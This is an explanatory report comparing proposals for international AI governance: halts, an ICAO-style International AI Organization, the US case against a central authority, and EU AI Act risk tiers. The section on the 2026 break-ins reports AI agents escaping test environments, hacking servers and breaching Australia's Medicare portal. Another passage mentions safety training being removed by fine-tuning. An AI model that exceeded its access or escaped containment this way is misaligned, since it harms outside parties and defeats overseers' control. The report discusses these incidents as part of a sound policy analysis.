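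The acceptable length of a halt depends heavily on these assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which is two-thirds of 1% of the world's population. If a superintelligence that went well would immediately prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it let die only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than two-thirds of a percentage point. A halt that removed a 10% risk entirely could last about 15 years before the deaths during it outnumbered the lives it was expected to save. If superintelligence prevented only half the deaths, the halt could last 30 years. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome with present methods, which would justify a halt of at least 75 years if superintelligence would otherwise prevent all deaths. Anyone who also counts future generations should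 accept a longer halt, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. On Bostrom's narrower view, a 10% risk alone would not justify a halt of several decades unless the benefits were slow or incomplete.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* is a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. The page argues that delay would cause no net loss of life, because superintelligence would kill the same patients it might have cured. That is persuasive only if catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the patients would have lived to benefit. Its better argument is that medical research can continue without superintelligence, and the exemptions for drug discovery and diagnosis in MIRI's draft support this. However, nobody knows how many of the cures that Amodei expects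 could come from specialised models, and the draft would block the general-purpose models that might find the rest.

Scher and colleagues do not estimate the lost economic growth. Poor countries would bear some of that loss, though they would have no vote on the Council and no frontier companies to restrain. The draft offers members access to AI chips for permitted uses, but that would not replace the gains from better models.

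Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage" to research outside AI but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a halt last. Even if they are right, the restrictions would still cause losses. More efficient training methods would save electricity and help small developers compete, but the draft would restrict them because of that efficiency. Governments might pay owners to hand over their chips, but the draft offers no compensation to a start-up whose business plan depended on the next generation of models.

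## The case for global standards enforced by national regulators

A treaty could also set minimum safety standards for frontier AI and leave national regulators to enforce them on the developers in their territory. An international body would check that each state applied the standards, but it would not regulate companies itself.

Supporters argue that an international standard can cover the dangers governments agree about and leave the rest to national law. The European Union protects privacy more strictly than the United States, for example, but every government wants to prevent an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon. National regulators also know local conditions. Software that suggests diagnoses may be worth allowing in a district with one doctor for 20,000 people, even if it makes more mistakes than a city hospital would accept. An international office would have to write one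 rule for both places or a long list of exceptions.

National rules alone would not be enough, because a government may relax its rules to help its own companies, and others may follow. A common minimum standard limits how much governments can relax their rules. Many companies would welcome one, since meeting one set of requirements costs less than meeting many, and companies under strict rules want their foreign rivals to face them too.

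### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, turned this idea into a detailed design. The twelve authors, two of them from Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It would work as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up their own licensing and liability rules and help other governments to create similar agencies.
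2. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with these regulators, companies and academics. States keep some choice over how their laws meet the standards.
3. The IAIO certifies jurisdictions, not companies or models. It checks whether a state has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Participating states refuse to import AI products from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to them.
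5. As an optional extra, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a state that breaks the rules also hurts the punisher, so each member would prefer that another do it. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, the punishment takes effect by default, and a government that wants to spare the offender has to get the rules changed. But this version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues concede that it might collapse if a key state left.

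The standards could require each state to license models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. MIRI's ban would also begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, although Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the licensing threshold as training methods improve. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers training frontier models.

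These two thresholds leave a gap in reporting. At the speed MIRI assumes for Nvidia's H100 chips, a data centre with 900 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. The developer would need a licence for the model, but the data centre would be too small to be required to report a developer who had not applied for one.

### How the system works in civil aviation

Trager and colleagues based much of their design on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO sets minimum standards, audits each state's system for overseeing aviation, and publishes how far the state complies, but it does not license pilots. National regulators decide what to do with the audit results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts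 foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. A country therefore has to supervise its airlines properly if they want to fly to the largest markets.

Suppose a developer in country A wants to sell a model in country B. A's regulator tests the model and licenses it. B allows the sale without repeating the tests because the IAIO has audited A's regulator and certified A. If a later audit finds that the regulator has stopped checking models properly, A loses its certificate and B closes its market to all of A's developers. Those developers then have a strong reason to press their government to fix the regulator.

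Governments can also act on their own in an emergency. In 2015 a Russia-bound charter flight crashed shortly after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport. Other governments can consider such a decision when making their own, and ICAO can investigate and suggest improvements.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying became much safer under ICAO, but engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over the same period. Trager and colleagues attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, regional bodies and the industry.

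The analogy is weakest for imports, because a country can keep out an aircraft, but people there can get a dangerous open-weight model without anyone selling it to them. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and says export controls would have to develop further.

### Speed and trade secrets

When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues think politics would make the Council's response too slow for AI. Under their system, a national regulator could suspend a developer's licence itself, and other states could restrict imports under laws they already had. Trager and colleagues also expect the IAIO to revise its standards regularly, as aviation and shipping bodies do.

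The organisation might not need a treaty, because its force would come from national trade laws. The International Organization for Standardization and the non-profit body that manages internet domain names were both created without one. Treaties can also be negotiated quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years after they wrote, the IAIO still did not exist, so their argument about speed applies better to running the system than to starting it.

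They also think their system would protect trade secrets better than direct inspection. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer trained it, and an international inspector could pass this on to a rival. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. In the IAIO system, American officials would examine American developers, and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones. The international staff would examine only the regulators, who would act as a "firewall".

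The standards could still reveal some secrets. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold for its method should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but explaining the change would tell competitors that the method exists. One remedy is to copy the IAEA, which handles intelligence from governments through private briefings for the director-general and a few trusted staff. Another is to let a state recommend a standard without giving its reasons, although other states would find this less convincing. Trager and colleagues expect these procedures to help but not to solve the problem completely.

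Because of the firewall, the IAIO would depend on national regulators for much of its evidence about the most dangerous models, a drawback that its proponents discuss less. If a government wanted to hide a failure by its leading company, international staff would be less likely to notice it than inspectors inside the company would.

### Proposals in late 2026

OpenAI adopted part of this approach in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026. It asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, and compared the arrangement with aviation and financial stability, where states share standards but keep their own authority. Constantin reported that the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies, and build on the safety institutes of ten other countries.

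The proposal concentrates on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. Standards could cover three matters:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research inside a company AI already does on its own
- which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by people
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

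Governments would be free to ignore these standards. But *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that eleven days earlier OpenAI had requested binding national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before a model's release. The two requests are compatible because national law would make the rules binding. But OpenAI did not propose certifying states or closing markets to those that ignored the standards. Its list of institutes also omitted China, although *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the United States was making tentative approaches to China about AI, including a possible hotline.

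Altman made a similar argument at the Security Council two days later. He requested common standards that would include human oversight and let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share threats. The standards should support both open and closed developers and not lock in the leading companies, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Altman added that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. But no test can show that a risk is zero, so states would still have to agree on a pass mark.

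Amodei's request was closer to Trager and colleagues' design because it included checks on governments. He wanted verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether other states were keeping their commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that mattered to global security. Xinhua's account mentions no penalty for a state that broke its commitments.

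By December, OpenAI wanted limits on how far AI could exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each successive threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people could monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

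Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. He hopes the G20 will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

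Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading countries would regulate AI at home first and then align their rules. Britain is instead seeking international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Waiting avoids a national law that might later conflict with the common standard. But the IAIO would certify only states that had put its standards into law, so Britain would probably fail its first audit. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the Compact also needs the United States and China, but the United States rejected global governance of AI in September.

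The published outlines of these proposals lack the trade penalties that the IAIO would rely on for enforcement, which could be a serious omission. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work.

### Poor countries and innocent exporters

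Trade penalties fall on a whole country. If a government failed its audit because it could not supervise one large data centre, a local company selling accounting software might lose its foreign customers too.

Trager and colleagues describe the import ban in two ways that would affect this company differently. In one version, importers accept AI products only if the whole supply chain is in certified jurisdictions, which would exclude the company. In the other, importers consider only where the AI was trained, so the company could keep exporting if its software ran on a model from a certified country. Even this version could block chairs designed with a small, harmless model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues focus on frontier AI and may not intend this, but states would need to limit the ban explicitly to frontier models and products built on them.

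Under international trade law, a state defending a ban at the World Trade Organization may have to show that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think their proposed controls would probably pass this test if they reduced the risks effectively. A ban on uncertified frontier models has a much better chance of passing than a ban on products that pose little risk.

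A state that cannot afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies directly. The state would still impose any penalties, but it would not have to pay to build a technical agency, keep it up to date and protect its data. The IAIO would also train officials. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, while France, Britain and Singapore provided courses, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

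This is a good reply for governments that want to comply, though it does not help an exporter whose government refuses. The IAIO could certify such a company separately, but this would reduce the pressure that the ban is meant to put on its government.

### Extra duties and weak regulators

States could still demand more than the minimum. Suppose 20 countries each add a test that costs a developer $300,000. Selling in all of them would cost an extra $6 million, which a frontier company could pay but many start-ups could not. Trager and colleagues accept that regional groups and allies may set stricter rules and see this as compatible with a global minimum. They also note that trade law relies heavily on international standards to judge technical barriers, which should discourage rules that merely protect local companies.

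A more direct solution would be to ban duplicate tests. Trager and colleagues describe such a rule at the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, but do not include one in their own design. With such a ban, states could keep their own rules on privacy or medical use while accepting one another's test results on biological weapons.

A weak regulator may instead license a dangerous model that certified countries then accept. Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would judge results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already does this by assessing countries on 11 outcomes. Regulators in large markets could also make their own checks, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that an IAIO certificate would be worth less if these regulators began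 inspecting foreign developers themselves.

Withdrawing a certificate would work best against small countries. The United States can ban a small country's airlines with little disruption to American travellers. But the United States also has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If its AI regulator became lax, other states would have to cut off American models that their own hospitals and businesses used. Writing the penalty into law in advance would make it harder to avoid, but governments could still change the law, and many probably would. The IAIO would then have the least influence over the countries where companies build the most dangerous models.

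## The case against a central authority

The United States, where companies build many of the most capable models, opposes any central AI authority. American officials and other critics argue that central control would slow useful work, stop countries from trying different rules and learning from the results, and put power over AI in too few hands.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally or govern it globally. The UN's transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records his argument that broad over-regulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny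 and conquest". He described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress. He proposed that allies buy complete packages of American AI technology and build their own systems on them, instead of adopting common rules.

The US position hardly changed over the following year. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, recommended "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies that leave entrepreneurs and researchers free to build, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.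 He said he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Delay is a more serious worry with an international regulator than with a national one. If one country delays a tool for reading X-rays by a year, patients elsewhere can still get it, but a global licensing body would delay it for everyone. This applies only to an authority that can withhold permission. A body that only published test methods or collected incident reports would not delay new tools.

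The American argument also depends on a low estimate of the danger. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, links the government's stance to its scepticism about large-scale risks and its aim of making American AI the world's standard. If the chance of catastrophe is negligible, even a light safety rule is not worth its burden, and that is reason enough to reject an authority. But Kratsios gave the Security Council no evidence that the chance is negligible. Other governments will also notice that the country with the leading companies has the most to lose from common limits.

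### Self-regulation under the September accord

A week after his UN speech, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest American AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls," have an independent auditor assess whether they worked, and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports. The companies also agreed to protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

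Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to watch over it. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

An arrangement like this has advantages. The companies can start without waiting for legislatures to ratify anything, and the engineers who know the models best can design the controls. Start-ups that did not sign have no new duties. However, a company that breaks a moral commitment risks only embarrassment. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also want to keep regulators away, and a company that informs on a competitor can expect retaliation. The accord also leaves out foreign developers. Amodei, who signed it, said at the White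 House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### What countries can learn from different rules

US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could act as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Opponents of a central authority can make the same argument about nations. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so a single global rule would be a guess, and there would be no results from other countries to compare it with. Governments are already trying different approaches. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) describes the EU's risk-based law and a debate among American lawmakers about a mandatory "kill switch", and notes that China and Singapore have their own frameworks.

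Suppose two countries have AI industries of similar size, and only the second requires outside audits. If the first has 20 serious incidents a year and the second has 10, the totals after two years will be 40 and 20, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Other governments could then copy the audits, or drop them if they had made no difference.

Comparing countries' rules works for harms that are fairly common, but it cannot show which rules prevent catastrophes. If 20 countries each faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, we would expect to wait 50 years for the first one, and a single event would be little evidence of whose rules were better. Few countries have frontier developers on which to test their rules. Brandeis's condition that an experiment not put others at risk also fails, because a catastrophe caused by one country's lax rules could kill people in all the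 others.

Letting each country experiment with its own rules also costs firms money, because a developer that sells in 20 countries has to learn and follow 20 sets of rules. People who oppose a central authority in order to protect small companies therefore have a reason to want countries to accept one another's test results. Minimum standards like those Trager and colleagues proposed would still let governments experiment with everything else.

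### Who would hold the power

Governments and companies would have reason to try to capture a body that could decide who may build the most capable AI. A government that controlled it could hold back rival countries, and a company with friends on the body's staff could hold back competitors. If the body abused its position, a developer could not escape by moving abroad. Kratsios's warning about tyranny reflects this fear. At the same 2025 meeting, Russia's representative objected to the Security Council handling AI on the grounds that Western states held too many of its seats.

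Other speakers thought the lack of an authority was the greater threat. Yoshua Bengio warned that advanced AI could tip the balance of power towards a few companies, countries or individuals. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the world would need a global governance framework to limit the harm from a few countries and private companies holding such immense power. His argument is strong for countries with no frontier developers, because they are already subject to decisions made elsewhere. An American company can change or withdraw a model that a hospital in Freetown uses without giving Sierra Leone any say in the decision.

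The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason to limit an authority's powers and divide control over it, for example by requiring it to publish reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals. It is a reason to have no authority only if the companies and governments that now control frontier AI are less likely to abuse their power than the authority would be.

### Slow to create and hard to change

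Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other international institutions to examine what happens when governments put an issue under one body instead of several. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, covers most trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

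Central bodies take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. On that schedule, an AI treaty whose negotiators first met in January 2027 would bind nobody until 2038. Adding members slows the talks further. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on 38%. Negotiations over a new technology are especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI.

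A central body can be brittle. The features that keep it stable also make it slow to react to problems outside its original mission. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. When one institution handles every issue, its failure affects all of them, and a public failure could discredit better proposals that come later. A weak institution that survives may do as much damage by blocking its replacement. Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends more on an institution's design than on centralisation itself, and their suggested remedies include expiry dates and regular renegotiation.

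A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they add that having many bodies can favour the powerful too, because only a large company can send people to every meeting.

The last difficulty is a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for every other country, and the United States later left. AI governance faces the same choice. The UN's Global Dialogue has wide participation but no power over developers, while MIRI's strict draft treaty would begin with only two countries on its council.

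Cihon and colleagues also found advantages in centralisation, such as political weight. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

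A central authority would also cost states less, because they wouldn't have to pay for several secretariats, send delegates to several sets of meetings or file several sets of reports. Poor countries would gain most. A small state that wants to influence AI rules in 2027 will have to follow the UN Dialogue in New York, the G20 talks on Britain's proposed compact and China's new organisation in Shanghai. Each of these bodies will also need AI experts, who are scarce and expensive.

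Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than having no central body. This is a good argument against hastily founding an authority with a broad mandate and no way to amend it, but not against a narrow body that states can revise.

### Restricting open-weight models

A newer objection concerns the power to restrict open-weight models, which an authority might have. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such restrictions may make AI less safe if governments offer no supervised alternative. He thinks people who lose legal access will look for models elsewhere, moving their activity from places that auditors can partly see to places where they see almost nothing.

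He supports this with evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned. Demand would be strongest in poorer countries. Only 30 countries host public cloud facilities with AI processors, so a downloaded model is often the most practical way to run AI without depending on a foreign provider.

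Gomes also doubts that keeping a model closed protects its safeguards. In one experiment he cites, researchers broke the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by using OpenAI's own service to train it further on ten harmful examples. This cost them less than $0.20.

The evidence that people evade restrictions does not show that restrictions increase the total danger. The smuggling case concerns chips, and the survey concerns office workers, most of whom presumably wanted help with ordinary tasks. A ban that some users evaded could still reduce risk if it kept a dangerous model from most people who would misuse it. The comparison with closed models is also incomplete, because a company can screen the examples customers submit and suspend their accounts, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

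The objection is strongest when only some countries impose the restriction, since users can then turn to developers in the others. An agreement with wide membership would leave them fewer alternatives. Gomes himself wants an international institution like the IAEA, with safeguards built into AI chips so that models could circulate widely while inspectors checked how people ran them. His paper therefore supports a different kind of authority more than it supports having none.

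### The 2026 break-ins

The case against an authority is weakest where one country's AI harms another. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI operating outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). By then, revelations that rogue AI models had hacked servers had intensified the debate over regulation, as Chee and colleagues report.

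By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running software or using websites. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

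The September accord would help with part of this problem. Better internal controls might stop an agent from entering someone else's system, and an auditor might find weak controls before an agent got past them. But the auditors would report to the board of the company that ran the agent, so Australia would still depend on that company's willingness to inform it.

Governments with large markets have more influence because they can threaten to close those markets. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The plan supports the opponents' view that national and regional regulators can act without a central authority. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond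 the reach of EU law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). A threat to close the market is also less direct when the harm comes from a model that isn't yet on sale, and smaller countries can't make that threat as effectively.

A licensing authority might not have prevented these break-ins either. Some of the agents escaped during testing, which such an authority would require before release. It could have set rules for containing a model during tests, but nothing in the incidents suggests that its rules would have been better than a national regulator's.

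The Australian case gives clearer support for a narrower duty, under which a developer or its government must tell an affected country within days. States agreed on a similar duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The AI duty would require no licences or limits on training, so it would do little to slow developers or restrict experiments. But it would work only if companies detected break-ins and reported them honestly. To check that, outsiders would have to see the companies' records, and the American objection to international control would apply again.

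## Whether applications can be sorted by risk

An authority that wanted to leave spam filters unregulated would need a rule for distinguishing them from dangerous systems. The European Union made the first comprehensive attempt at such a rule. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by purpose, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act is a useful test of risk tiers because regulators in 27 countries must apply the same tiers, and researchers have tried to sort real products into them.

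### The four tiers

| Tier | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A listed practice, such as social scoring by governments or subliminal manipulation | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas | Manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and monitor the system after sale |
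| Transparency | Talking to people or generating synthetic content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content |
| Minimal-risk | Everything else | None specific to the tier, though developers may adopt voluntary codes |

The eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses that the Act lists within each area count as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on a business that only uses it.

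### Four tools, and the exemption for narrow tasks

An ordinary spam filter is not put to any of the listed uses, so it is minimal-risk. A customer-service chatbot belongs in the transparency tier, whose duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. If a bank let the same chatbot judge whether customers were creditworthy, the chatbot would become high-risk.

A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this remains true when recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are still a main input to their decision and could rank women or disabled candidates lower. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a developer can't avoid the classification by adding it.

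A tool that only reformats applications is harder to place, because it is also part of recruitment. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
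- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

A tool that converts file formats can qualify for the exemption, and so can one that sorts degrees into standard categories, provided it attaches no weight to them. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's abilities, reliability or other personal characteristics. The developer decides whether its tool qualifies, but it must document its reasons, show them to authorities on request, and register the tool in an EU database.

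A small new feature can move a product into a different tier. Suppose the reformatting tool gains a button that marks each applicant's experience as "useful" or "less useful". Under the draft guidelines, the tool would lose its exemption, because the labels are a judgement that could affect who gets an interview. Similarly, the European Commission treats software that writes job descriptions as exempt if a recruiter supplies the required qualifications, but as high-risk if the software chooses them and can affect who gets the job.

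Sorting by use lets the law treat similar software differently where the consequences differ. Credit-scoring software is in the high-risk tier when it scores people but not when it scores companies. But the sorting depends on the system's role in a decision, and regulators don't separately assess how much harm the system is likely to do.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for this. He argues that legislators set the tiers from the top down, with little empirical evidence and without weighing an application's benefits against its risks, so the Act regulates some areas too much and others too little. Suppose trials showed that a ranking tool rejected fewer qualified disabled applicants than human recruiters did. The Act would still classify the tool as high-risk, and an employer that avoided it because of the paperwork would keep making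 worse decisions. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

His criticism is fair, but assessing every hiring tool individually would bring back the burden that tiers are meant to avoid. Ebers also acknowledges that some harms, including many to fundamental rights, are hard to quantify. It may be better to correct the list as evidence arrives. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses under set conditions. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This resembles tacit acceptance in a treaty, except that two institutions hold the veto instead of dozens of states.

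### How well the sorting has worked

In 2021 the European Commission forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German AI initiative, tested the proposed rules on 106 systems that companies used or could use. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

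These figures are dated. They are based on drafts of the Act and do not account for the Article 6(3) exemption, as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes. The exemption probably settles some of the unclear cases, though developers now have to decide what counts as a "narrow" task. Most of the systems came from industry, and the sample leaned towards Germany and the rest of the EU.

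Sorting systems by risk also took both legal and technical expertise. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which also used an early draft, the computer scientists and the lawyer each spotted high-risk systems that the other had missed. A large company can put both kinds of expert on the question, but a start-up with six engineers would have to hire a lawyer to find out whether its system was high-risk.

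The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups before the Commission published its draft guidelines. A language model sorted 2,451 uses of AI described on the start-ups' websites and in their product materials, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each start-up received the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 start-ups that the researchers could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a prohibited product. The researchers could not classify the other 69, or 11% of the sample, because their public descriptions lacked detail or because the tier depended on how customers would use the product.

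The Commission forecast the share of AI applications that would be high-risk, while the appliedAI Institute measured the share of start-ups, which had about four applications each on average. The institute concludes that its share is well above the Commission's forecast, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk application, those applications would make up 5.8% of the total, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If most had several, the share could be above 15%. It is impossible to tell from the published counts which is true. The institute's measure is better for estimating the burden on small companies, though, because a start-up with a single high-risk product still has to set up a compliance system.

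The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% suggests the final text is easier to apply, although the samples and methods differed too much for a firm comparison. Many developers still lacked official examples when they needed them. The Commission published its draft guidelines 21 months after the Act entered into force, and they are not binding.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate the appliedAI Institute cites comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues. They calculated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. That is roughly €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. With the same costs, a company with five employees would pay €43,000 to €64,000 per employee.

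The estimate depends on what the company already has. A maker of medical devices may be able to extend its existing quality-management system, while a software start-up may have to build one and train its staff. A second product should cost less because it can share much of the first one's system. The cost also depends on who does the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Some developers can do it themselves, but others must pay an outside body.

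Renda and colleagues made their estimate before legislators had finalized the Act's duties. The appliedAI Institute cites two other 2021 analyses, by Laurer and colleagues and by Mueller, on the difficulty of estimating these costs. The institute expects start-ups to need consultants or lawyers, and to face a steep learning curve if they have never worked under regulation, which suggests that the estimate could be too low for some of them. None of these figures measures how much the rules would benefit the people they protect, so they can't establish whether the burden is proportionate.

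The institute had not yet detected any reaction to these costs among investors, since private funding did not differ between its high-risk and low-risk start-ups. But the high-risk duties had not begun, so this is weak evidence that the duties will be harmless.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the Act before most of the high-risk duties took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed several dates:

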